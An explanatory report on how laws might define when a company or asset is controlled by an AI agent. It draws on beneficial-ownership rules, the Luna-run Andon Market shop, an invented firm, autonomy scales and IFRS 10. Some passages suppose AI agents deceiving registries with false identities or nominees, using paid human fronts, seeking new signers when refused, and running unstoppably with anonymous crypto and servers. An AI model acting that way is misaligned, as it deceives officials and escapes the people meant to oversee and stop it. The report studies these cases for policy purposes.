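# Defining when an asset or company counts as controlled by an AI system

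## Why a law would need to say who is in control

For regulators, an AI system controls an asset or a company when software decides what happens to the money or the business while a human or a company holds the legal title. The software is usually an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as paying, ordering or signing. Members of the Ohio General Assembly and the Missouri House of Representatives have introduced bills that would deny any AI system the status of owner, controller or title holder of property. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a Delaware draft that would let AI agents manage a new type of company. Argentina also has a draft. To apply a rule that limits, registers or taxes AI-held wealth, officials need a way to tell a person who uses an AI from a person who only holds the title for one.

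Ownership records do not show whether an AI system controls an asset, because only a legal person can hold title. A legal person is a human or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems do not qualify. In 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, wrote that it was unclear whether any AI system was yet advanced enough to warrant legal personality, though it expected the option to get more attention if the technology moved quickly, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. But an AI agent can run a company, and a company can own almost anything. Wyoming goes further and recognises as legal entities certain organisations that software may manage, according to *Predictions and facts* by Open Ownership, which helps governments build registers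 of company owners. The wealth that an agent directs is therefore recorded in the name of a human or an organisation, just as other wealth is.

### Ownership, control and benefit

Ownership, control and benefit usually go together, but they need separating here. Ownership is legal title, such as shares, a deed or an account in someone's name. Control is the power to decide what the company or asset does. Benefit is the money or use someone gets from it. A shopkeeper who owns her company, runs it and lives on its profits has all three, so nobody needs to ask which one the law means.

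Control can be further divided into legal control, which rests on an enforceable right such as a majority of votes, and actual control, which someone exercises in fact, whether or not any right supports it. Most definitions of ownership for transparency purposes rely on shareholdings or votes, although people can run a company without holding any shares, as Andres Knobel observes in *Beneficial ownership definitions*. Knobel leads the work on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a research and campaign group, and has written more than most about how AI affects it.

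A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset, whoever's name is on the record. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has banks look for this person in steps, which *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) sets out. The bank first looks for anyone with 25 per cent of the shares. If it finds nobody, or has doubts, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it records the senior manager.

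At every step, the bank looks for a human. That made sense when a hidden controller could only be another human. If an AI agent makes the decisions, the bank skips it and records the next person the steps identify.

### Knobel's four cases

Knobel sorted the ways in which AI might enter a company's ownership and control in the Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025). He distinguishes four:

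1. A human registers and controls the company, and uses AI to make a fake identity with false documents.
2. A human controls the company, and AI automates its registration, down to the choice of name and country.
3. A person registers the company but lets only AI control it.
4. AI registers the company and controls it, with no human involved.

People have long used fake identities, but the tools for creating them have improved. Knobel compares these identities to nominees, who lend their names to someone else's company. The practical concern is whether a registry can detect a nominee who does not exist. He compares automated registration to the creation of shelf companies, which people form in bulk to sell later. He wants governments to regulate or prevent automated registration, but does not think it creates a completely new type of risk.

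The new problem is control by an AI system, regardless of who filed the company's papers. Knobel limits this to systems with substantial autonomy, whose output even their developers cannot always predict or explain. In his view, someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls it, because the software only carries out instructions given beforehand. But he argues that a founder with no technical background who simply pays for an autonomous AI service has no real influence over the company's decisions. A legislature could still name the founder as beneficial owner because the founder holds the shares, but it would then be relying on ownership rather than control.

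If an AI system also registers the company, even the shareholdings may not reveal a person in control. For example, someone might ask an open-source model to make money, and the model might respond by setting up companies that the person does not own. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), also by Knobel and published in ACAMS Today, describes an agent that is told to design the most appealing shoe and starts selling shoes to test their appeal, which requires a company and a bank account. It would have to cheat to get them. The British incorporation form, for instance, requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, so the agent would need a false identity, a ready-made company or a hired nominee.

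Open Ownership knew of no precedent for an AI owning and controlling a company without human involvement. Knobel speculates that such companies may already exist unnoticed, since few countries have public registers where anyone could look. His reasons for worrying about them are stronger. Criminal law works partly by deterrence, and prison would not deter an AI agent. An agent could also form hundreds of companies with limited liability, leaving creditors with no director or owner to pursue. In ACAMS Today, he proposes requiring every company to have at least one human who answers for what it does and whose identity officials check at incorporation and at each change of ownership. The earlier article for the Tax Justice Network instead proposes counting people who benefit from a company among its beneficial owners.

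A company that a person registers and an AI runs is much less speculative. Something close to it has been doing business in San Francisco since spring 2026.

### Andon Market

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop on Union Street that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave in real settings, opened the shop in April 2026 as an experiment. It leased the premises for three years and gave Luna $100,000 to spend, a company card, internet access and instructions to run a shop profitably, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist.

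Luna also hired the staff. Andon Labs' founders say they only watched while it advertised on job sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and turned down people with computer science backgrounds (Leib 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). By late April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales, while rent was about $7,500 a month.

Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, published in Luna's name thirteen days after the shop opened, lists the bank account among the agent's tools. According to the post, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval, but refers broken tools and strategic uncertainties to "the Board". The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is the agent's own account on the shop's promotional site, but it is consistent with what the founders say about the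 hiring.

People or companies hold almost everything with legal weight at Andon Market. Andon Labs is the tenant and formally employs the workers, on guaranteed pay. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) describes it as the company that owns the store. Andon Market's website nonetheless carries the sentence "I own this store" over Luna's name, which is legally wrong but roughly describes who chooses goods such as the candles.

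In August 2026 an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the news spread as the first firing of a human by an AI. According to Stan, however, Luna had drafted an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Two months before the dismissal, the co-founder Lukas Petersson had presented the company's shops and cafés as businesses with no human decision-makers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. That may be accurate for decisions such as the price of a candle, but it was not accurate for the dismissal, because humans raised the question and made the final decision.

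So who controls Andon Market depends on the decision in question. It also depends on how much weight to give a power that its holder rarely uses, since Andon Labs could presumably step in on pricing too.

### Marram Trading

Andon Labs has good reason to publish how its experiment works, but legislators also have to consider owners who publish nothing. Real cases also have complicating details, so the example here is an invented company, Marram Trading Ltd. It has one human shareholder, who is also its only director, and an AI agent with access to its bank account. The company might work in any of three ways.

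- Version A: she sets the strategy and reads the agent's reports. The agent does the rest.
- Version B: the agent puts every proposal to her, and she approves each one within seconds, because it is usually right.
- Version C: she takes a fixed fee to sign what the agent sends her, and passes the profits on as the agent directs.

In version C she is a front, a person who holds title or office in name while someone or something else makes the decisions. She has ownership and legal control, but she lacks actual control and gets none of the benefit apart from her fee. In version B she keeps the profits, but her approvals look like rubber-stamping, which is approving a decision without considering whether to approve it. The opposite is meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to decide otherwise, and who uses them. She has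 the authority, but her signature doesn't show whether she has the rest or uses it.

Most people would describe version A as a human using a tool, but she approves fewer individual transactions there than in version B, possibly none. A test that counted human approvals would therefore wrongly rank version B as more under human control.

A bank that follows the Task Force's steps would treat all three companies alike. She holds all the shares, so the bank would record her name and stop. If a clerk had doubts about version C, the clerk would then check who controls the company by other means. If no other human controls the agent, the clerk would find nobody, move on to the senior manager, and record her name again.

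### What the definition is for

Where the line should fall among these versions depends on what happens to the people on the wrong side of it. A definition can be too narrow and miss cases the law was meant to reach, or too broad and cover cases it was not. Which error is worse depends on the law's purpose. Existing law already varies its definitions by purpose. Knobel warns in 2026 slides that beneficial ownership is one concept in money-laundering rules, another in double tax treaties and a third in securities law.

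**Prohibition** is the harshest use of a definition of control. Ohio's House Bill 469, which was still in committee in April 2026 according to the Ohio House of Representatives, would void any appointment of an AI system as officer, director or manager of a company. If a ban catches a business by mistake, the owner may have to unwind it, so the definition has to be narrow, and clear enough for her to tell whether the ban applies before she connects the agent to the bank. Version C is the natural target of a ban, and version A should fall outside it. But the Ohio bill's clauses on title and office would have trouble reaching even version C, because they refuse to recognize software as holding either, and at Marram the human is the shareholder and the director.

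Registration requires only a form and perhaps a fee from the owner, so a legislature can cover more companies. It might use a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from certain facts unless the person affected proves otherwise. For example, any company whose agent can move money unaided could count as AI-controlled until the owner shows that she is in charge. All three versions of Marram would then start on the register, and the owner in version A could have it removed by proving her control. But too broad a presumption would make the register useless, because an investigator learns nothing from finding a name on a list of every firm with automated payments.

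Liability determines who pays when something goes wrong. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) quotes the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, who wants courts to find "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Under the bill, the user or the developer is liable for harm that an AI tool causes, directly or indirectly, so no court would have to decide whether the AI was in control. The aim is to reach somebody who could have prevented the harm or can afford to compensate for it. In version C, that may be the deployer (the person or company that put the agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built it) rather than the woman with the fixed fee.

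Tax authorities care about where the income goes and from whom they can collect. They already use ownership records for this. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes how one authority wrote to people who were no longer registered as beneficial owners to remind them that they might owe capital gains tax on shares they had sold. The International Bar Association's *Who really has beneficial ownership?* explains that France levies a three per cent tax on real estate owned by foreign entities and makes certain exemptions conditional on naming the ultimate beneficial owners. In versions A and B of Marram, the profits stay with the shareholder, and ordinary taxes on her and the company will cover them. In version C, a tax on her personal income would cover little more than the fee. A special tax on AI-held wealth would also have to rely on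 facts that an inspector can check every year, such as payments out of the account. It would change behaviour much more than a registration form does. For example, if version C paid a higher rate than version B, the agent's cheapest response might be to let the shareholder keep some of the profit.

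## Degrees of delegation from a tool to a manager

Engineers have been grading how much people hand over to machines since the 1970s, and a legislature that wants to tell Marram's versions A, B and C apart could borrow one of their scales. The first came out of work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a distant operator and a computer might share jobs such as searching underwater and recovering objects. Their scale has ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated for automation in general:

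1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then has to tell the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
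10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

A lawyer would probably look most closely at the step from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the agent acts only if the human approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. Versions B and C of Marram are both at level 5, because the agent waits for a signature. Version A is around level 7, because the agent acts and then reports.

### Five roles for the user

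*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a scale for present-day software based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI. The paper illustrates every level with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and changes only the division of work between user and agent.

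| Level and role of the user | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request, for example by summarising a document. | The user controls the whole workflow. |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel. | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. | The user can comment, ask for changes or pause the work, but may have no means of taking over. |
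| 4. Approver | The agent plans and acts. It turns to the user when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. | The user approves or refuses. |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles. | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Version A of Marram is hard to classify. The shareholder is a consultant if she comments on the reports and the agent adjusts. If she only reads them, she is close to an observer, although her power to rewrite the strategy gives her more control than an off-switch would.

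In version B she is an approver, though one could argue for a still lower level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues count a capable agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, as version B's agent must. It doesn't matter that she approves everything within seconds, because their definition concerns how a developer designed the agent. However, they list rubber-stamping among the open questions at level 4, and they point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money carries much the same risk as one that needs none.

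The shareholder in version C is closer to a service that the agent uses than to its user. She approves things, as an approver does, but she is paid a fee to sign the documents the agent sends her, and she may never have asked it for anything. If Marram has a user in Feng and colleagues' sense, it is whoever put the agent to work, and that person does not appear in the company's papers.

So a law that set its threshold at level 5 might cover version A but would exclude version C, the opposite of what most legislators would want. Borrowing the scales' vocabulary is also risky, because the same term can refer to different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and another, by Feng and colleagues, on which the user is a "consultant" at level 3.

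### What people hand over in practice

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents caught on first and where their makers keep detailed logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of record. Anthropic could follow a piece of work from start to finish in its coding agent, Claude Code. It also sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models, but could not see how one action led to the next. Claude itself judged how risky each of these actions was and whether a human was involved.

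Claude Code at that time asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop). Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. It concedes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. If the first explanation is right, the owner in version A could be supervising her agent well without approving anything.

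Among the customers' agents, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. One group of actions, trading cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy. These trades are the closest example in the data to AI-held wealth, but Anthropic could not tell whether they were real. Supervision may be weaker in finance than in programming, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an investment takes much more effort.

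Newer figures suggest that a user's approval is a poor sign of the user's control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, including about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

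Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and none of the testers' own code was at risk, but the result fits earlier research on software warnings. According to work that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews, people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Showing people a request also does not mean they understand it.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A statute that counted human approvals could have reclassified many small businesses that day, even though nobody in them had decided anything. Cursor, which makes a competing tool, reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in its own automatic mode interrupt the user even once. Larger firms may be more cautious. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August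 survey of firms with autonomous agents. About 56 per cent let the agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the AI companies, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. On average, agents wrote 55 per cent of the code that went into the finished projects, but the agent wrote practically all of it in 41 per cent of sessions and the human did in 25 per cent. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46 per cent of their prompts, whether the agent was writing all the code or none. In this sample, the agent's share of the output gave little indication of how closely users were watching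 the agent.

The degree of delegation depends on the kind of decision. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do the work. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, where the human share is presumably lower. The agent may also influence the planning decisions that users make. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), analysts chose the option that researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour 86 per cent of the time.

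### Why a level does not make a threshold

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles to grade the risk of companies' in-house agents, cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a scale that has been used in regulation. But driving is one task, and the manufacturer decides in advance which parts of it the car will perform, while a company does many things at once. Marram's agent might reorder stock with nobody watching, ask before it hires anyone and have no part in negotiating the lease. If the law used the highest of these levels, it would cover any firm with automated payments. If it used the average, a firm could easily lower its level by adding more tasks for humans.

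In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to grade a whole area of its business by measuring how much of its AI research AI now performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the procedure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into 542 groupings and had models grade them on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August 2026, AI led about 26 per cent of the work and carried out none of it entirely alone. Anthropic could grade its work this way because it had complete access to its own records and some of the best models available, but a registry official assessing an ordinary company would have neither. The result also does not mean that Claude controls a quarter of Anthropic's research division or of the company as a whole.

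The level of delegation can also change during the working day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs the agent without manual approvals for all his own coding, but goes back to checking each item when the work affects other teams. Users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and Claude Code can return to manual approval by itself after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row. Two inspections on the same day could therefore record different levels.

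Feng and colleagues propose a partial answer, autonomy certificates, in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it can operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. This maximum is easier to verify than how the agent operates from day to day. But the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or environment changed, and a trading company's agent may gain a new supplier account every week. The certificate would also describe the agent, whereas applying a law on wealth requires information about the company that uses it.

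An agent's level leaves out some of what matters most about control, including who sets the goals. Feng and colleagues hold the request constant to make their levels comparable, which is sensible for their purpose but means the levels don't reflect how open the request is. An agent told to reorder candles whenever fewer than twenty remain could be at level 5. An agent told to make money however it can would be at level 4 if it asked before large payments, yet it has far more influence over what the business becomes, despite its lower level.

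Several legislatures have written human goals into their definitions of AI. Weitzel, who analysed a hundred definitions from laws, strategies and international agreements in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a mistake. If a law covers only systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", it excludes a system that has begun pursuing something else, which is the kind regulators most want to reach. It is better to treat who set the goals as a question of fact, and to allow "nobody" as an answer.

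The scale also does not specify who can stop the agent or undo its actions. At level 5 the user has an off-switch, but the user may not be the owner, and the switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. In version C the shareholder can refuse to sign, but the agent can look for somebody else who will. A level 5 agent might place an order that Marram can cancel within a week, which gives the owner a second chance to decide, or it might make a cryptocurrency transfer that nobody can reverse.

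### Counting decisions or counting money

A legislature could measure the agent's share of the company's decisions instead of using levels. Suppose Marram makes 10,000 decisions in a month, which together commit £2 million. The agent makes 9,990 of them, mostly small orders and refunds, and the shareholder makes the other ten, all large supply contracts.

| | Agent | Shareholder | Agent's share |
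|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Money committed | £400,000 | £1.6 million | 20% |
| Average per decision | about £40 | £160,000 | |

With a threshold of one half, Marram is AI-controlled by number and human-controlled by value.

The count is easy to manipulate because there is no fixed rule for what counts as one decision. In Weitzel's example, a user asks a computer to show a picture of a dog, and on an ordinary screen the computer sets more than two million pixels, none of which the user chooses individually. Marram could do the opposite and record all the agent's purchases on a given day as a single decision. That leaves 30 agent decisions a month against the shareholder's ten, or 75 per cent. If she then approves each contract clause by clause, at a hundred clauses per contract, her count rises to 1,000 and the agent's share falls to 2.9 per cent, even though the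 company has bought exactly the same goods.

A measure based on money is harder to fake, since money leaves bank records, but a determined owner could still manipulate it. She could personally approve £6 million of transfers between two of Marram's own accounts, which would cut the agent's share from 20 to 5 per cent. Or she could sign one £400,000 agreement with a wholesaler and let the agent choose every item under it, so that the records would show her committing all the money herself. The measure can also overstate the agent's role. If the agent buys and sells £10,000 of foreign currency 200 times in a month, it adds £2 million to its total, and its share rises to 60 per cent with only £10,000 at stake. Some important decisions, such as dismissing an employee, may commit no money at all.

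For a law about wealth, value is still the better starting point. The statute would need to exclude transfers within the company, count trading by the sum at risk, and attribute purchases under a general agreement to whoever chooses them. It would also need to cover an agent that drafts all ten large contracts for the shareholder to sign, because the £1.6 million counts as hers in the table whether or not she read them.

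The count is more useful as evidence of whether the human is considering the proposals. In version B, the shareholder receives 10,000 proposals a month, which would leave her less than a minute for each even if she spent a full 160-hour working month on nothing else. An inspector could conclude without watching her that she was not considering most of them.

Weitzel suggests that statutes replace the general term "autonomy" with autonomy over the specific decision that concerns the legislature, such as termination in a law on employment. A law on AI-held wealth could name borrowing, selling the company's main assets and paying out its profits. An inspector would still have to establish who really made those decisions, but there could be few enough to check. Marram might pay out profits a dozen times a year, and an inspector could ask who chose the recipients each time, which nobody could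 do for 120,000 decisions.

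## Telling control by an AI from control by the people behind it

An agent can choose each month who receives Marram's profits and still be carrying out someone else's wishes. For example, the shareholder might tell it to divide the money among her three children according to need. The agent would decide each payment, but she could change the rule or take the job away from it at any time. An official determining who controls the company would therefore need to know who made each decision, and also whether the agent was carrying out someone else's wishes and, if so, whose.

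The controller could be the AI itself, its deployer, its developer or whoever receives the profits. At Andon Market, Andon Labs is both the deployer and the company that stands to profit. In version C of Marram, these could be four separate parties. Suppose a man not named in the company's papers installed the agent and keeps its administrator password. A laboratory in another country built the model, and the agent sends the profits to the man's sister. The woman who signs for a fixed fee still holds all the shares.

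If the agent harmed somebody, a court might not need to choose between them. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that agency law already recognises that a person can act through a computer program, although he thinks this idea may be harder to apply to advanced AI. He expects that most harm will be traceable to a company's failures in design, testing, deployment or supervision. He sees two narrow gaps: harm that nobody could foresee despite taking reasonable care, and offences that require an intention nobody had. But a court can hold several parties liable without deciding which of them runs the business, while applying a law on AI-held wealth requires deciding whether any of them does.

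### Unpredictable software

Knobel compares the founder of the gold-trading company in his example to the settlor of a trust, who gives instructions for the trust to follow. The comparison no longer holds for software with "substantial autonomy" whose behavior its developers cannot always predict. His article for the Tax Justice Network takes this criterion from a definition of AI by Lothar Determann.

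In a statute, this criterion would cover far too much. Almost every language model is unpredictable in this sense, including one that only drafts Marram's emails, and so is a human buyer. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price would miss a saving if the market fell, so owners give managers discretion to respond to unforeseen events. Owners therefore want some unpredictability from the managers they hire. If it ended an owner's control, few employers would control their own firms.

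The criterion would also miss simple software. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. The program is predictable, but if the record of its owner disappeared, it would keep publishing and billing with nobody in charge. The gold trader would also keep running with nobody in charge if its founder died without sharing the password.

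Another problem is that Determann's definition depends on what developers know. If the laboratory later learned to predict its model's choices, Marram's legal status would change even though nobody at Marram had done anything differently.

An agent's unpredictability is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a test of AI control. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an agent generalises its goals from its training data and rewards, the provider's and user's instructions, and its surroundings. These are vague and often conflict, so an agent told to make money will fill in much of the goal itself. Control depends on whether a person could notice a result she dislikes and correct the agent.

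### Power, returns and the link between them

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10, sets out when one company must include another in its accounts. An investor controls a company only if it has power over the company, is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns.

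An investor has power over a company if it has existing rights to direct the activities that most affect the company's returns, such as buying and selling goods, managing investments or raising money. These rights count even if the investor has never used them. In one example, an investor has 40 per cent of the votes and a contractual right to appoint and remove the managers and set their pay. The contractual right gives the investor power, and the accountant must ignore how likely the investor is to exercise that right.

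However, the holder must be able to use the right in practice. The right may not count if using it would cost too much, if the holder cannot get the necessary information, or if nobody else could do the manager's job. Purely protective rights, such as a lender's right to seize assets when the borrower stops paying, also do not count.

Returns include dividends, fees and changes in the value of an investment. Accountants interpret "variable" broadly, so even a fixed fee for managing a company's assets counts as a variable return, because the company might do too badly to pay it.

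The link between power and returns separates people who decide for themselves from people who decide on behalf of others. Accountants call the latter "agents", which has nothing to do with software, so "representatives" is clearer here. A representative does not control the company, however many decisions it makes. If one party can remove a decision-maker without giving a reason, that alone is enough to make the decision-maker a representative. But a decision-maker whom no single party can remove may still be one. The accountant then weighs its discretion, other people's rights, its pay and its own stake, as in the standard's examples of fund managers:

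| Manager's stake | Who can remove the manager | Does the manager control the fund? |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, with narrow limits on investments | No investor has an effective right to | No |
| 2% | A majority of investors, but only for breach of contract | No |
| 20% | A majority of investors, but only for breach of contract | Possibly |
| 20% | An independent board, which appoints the manager each year | No |
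| 35%, bearing the first losses | A majority of many scattered investors, for any reason | Yes |

### Software that someone can switch off

An AI could never be the controller under a literal reading of IFRS 10, because power has to come from rights and software has none. A legislator can still use the standard's reasoning by treating the AI's access to the bank account as its authority to decide.

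In version A of Marram, the shareholder can disconnect the agent at any time without giving a reason, so the agent is her representative and the powers she has delegated to it count as her own. She also takes the profits and can change the strategy to increase them. She therefore controls the company, although the agent does nearly all the work. She also controls it in version B, because she can still refuse even though she routinely approves everything. Andon Labs likewise controls Andon Market, even if it never sets prices itself.

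The woman in version C has a formal right to dismiss the agent. But she has no password, sees no accounts and would gain nothing by dismissing it, and IFRS 10 treats all of these as evidence that a right is not real. The man can switch the agent off, but his sister gets the money. She may be what the standard calls a "de facto agent", someone who acts on another's behalf with or without a contract. Relatives are an obvious possibility. If he can direct her, her returns count together with his, and he controls Marram. (Company law might also treat him as a shadow director.) If she takes the money independently, neither of them meets the definition, because he has only the power and she has only the returns.

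The AI system's developer usually does not count as controlling the company that uses it. A company may depend heavily on a supplier without the supplier having power over it. The developer's right to cut off customers who break its terms resembles a franchisor's right to protect its brand, which does not normally amount to control of the franchisee.

These results suit a law meant to identify a responsible person, but they are much less useful for one meant to record which companies humans have stopped running. A shareholder who has not opened the agent's reports for three years still counts as in control if she could open them and act on them. A register of AI-run companies would have to record how she has used her rights as well as whether she has them.

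### Software that nobody can or will switch off

Suppose the shareholder in version A dies, nobody knows the password, and the agent keeps trading. Her heirs would inherit the shares and could ask the bank to freeze the account, so someone could still stop the agent. An agent that holds cryptocurrency and rents its servers anonymously is harder to stop, because there may be no bank to ask and no known hosting company.

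IFRS 10 would not make that agent the controller either. It owns no stake, and the fund manager with the 10 per cent stake shows that even a decision-maker whom nobody can remove may count as a representative. Presumably no single investor controls that fund. This is workable for accounting, because each investor only has to decide whether the fund belongs in its own accounts. For a legislature concerned about AI-held wealth, however, it would be wrong to conclude that nobody has control in the agent's case.

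The returns element would need adapting because software cannot enjoy a dividend. It can use money, however, and Fagan describes agents that might earn income, pay for servers and invest in new capabilities. A statute could count money that an agent may spend on its own running and growth as its return. An agent that kept £500,000 a year and spent it on computing power would then have power, returns and a link between them. An agent that gave all its profits to a hospital would have only power, so a legislature that wanted to cover it would have to drop the returns element for AI systems.

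People may also make software ownerless on purpose. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, worries that someone could program an AI to do what they want, renounce ownership and use its services tax-free. Fagan would assign the AI an owner. If it can be traced to a creator, it would generally belong to that person. If not, it would generally go to the first person to take custody of it, and the government could offer a bounty if the software was not worth the trouble of claiming. Assigning an owner would give the tax office someone to bill, but it would not establish who had been directing the money before.

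More often, an owner could stop her agent but chooses not to, and her reasons matter. If she leaves it running because she likes the results, she keeps her power. But suppose the agent has built a stock system that nobody else understands, and a week's interruption would cost Marram £600,000 in cancelled contracts, more than the company is worth. Under IFRS 10, a heavy penalty and the lack of a substitute both suggest that her right to remove the agent is not real. The right is probably real if another agent could take over within a few days. An inspector could check by asking Marram to run for a day without its agent.

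### Following the money

Knobel avoids much of this by proposing that the definition of beneficial owner also include any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. He argues that as long as humans set up AI-run companies for their own advantage, they will want the gains. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends, and Knobel reads the Financial Action Task Force's glossary as covering people who benefit from a company. According to the Tax Justice Network article, this broader definition might mean registers have to collect details of assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, whereas they now require little more than a passport.

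In version C, this would lead officials to the sister, whom they would never find by looking at shares and votes, and perhaps through her to the man with the password. But the sister may know only that Marram pays her every month. The payments do not show that she or any other human decides anything, because the agent might have picked her at random.

The proposal would also cover Marram's landlord, employees and customers, who all benefit in some way, so a statute would need to limit the definition to people who receive profits, probably above some minimum. If the agent reinvested all the profits, officials would find nobody who met that definition. Knobel's later article in ACAMS Today proposes requiring every company to have a human who is accountable for it, which would address that case.

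Knobel hopes that someone who counts as a company's owner because she benefits from it could be liable for harm the company causes. Making her bear some of the losses may be fair if she takes the profits, but it will not prevent much harm if she cannot stop the agent. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, tries to achieve both fairness and prevention. He starts from the American rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work, which he justifies by the employer's control over the employees and its benefit from their labour. He would treat harm caused by an algorithm as a company's own act only if the company had substantial control over the algorithm and took substantial benefits from it.

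It is hard to tell which company controls an algorithm when one designs it, a second owns it, a third uses it, a fourth owns the hardware and a fifth monitors and updates it. Instead of these roles, Diamantis would consider four powers: to design the algorithm, to modify it, to override its decisions and to shut it down. No single power is decisive, but a company with more of them has more control. A company may also hold a power indirectly, through its legal or economic influence over another company.

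Diamantis requires both elements because either one alone would blame too many people. The owner of a social media platform may have all four powers and still not deserve the blame when a user sends offensive messages. If benefit alone were enough, people who search the web would be liable for Google's conduct, which would make little sense. They get most of the benefit, according to estimates he cites that Google makes between about $10 and $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500.

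The combined test can leave a gap when a company benefits from a machine but does not control it. When a robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a car parts plant in 2015, her employer was benefiting from the robot's work, but Diamantis could not tell whether the employer had the power to modify, override or stop it. If the employer did not, he would look for another company that did. He also concedes that judges would struggle to say how much control or benefit is "substantial". Diamantis (2022), *Employed Algorithms*, develops the same two elements into a proposal to treat some algorithms as employees for liability purposes.

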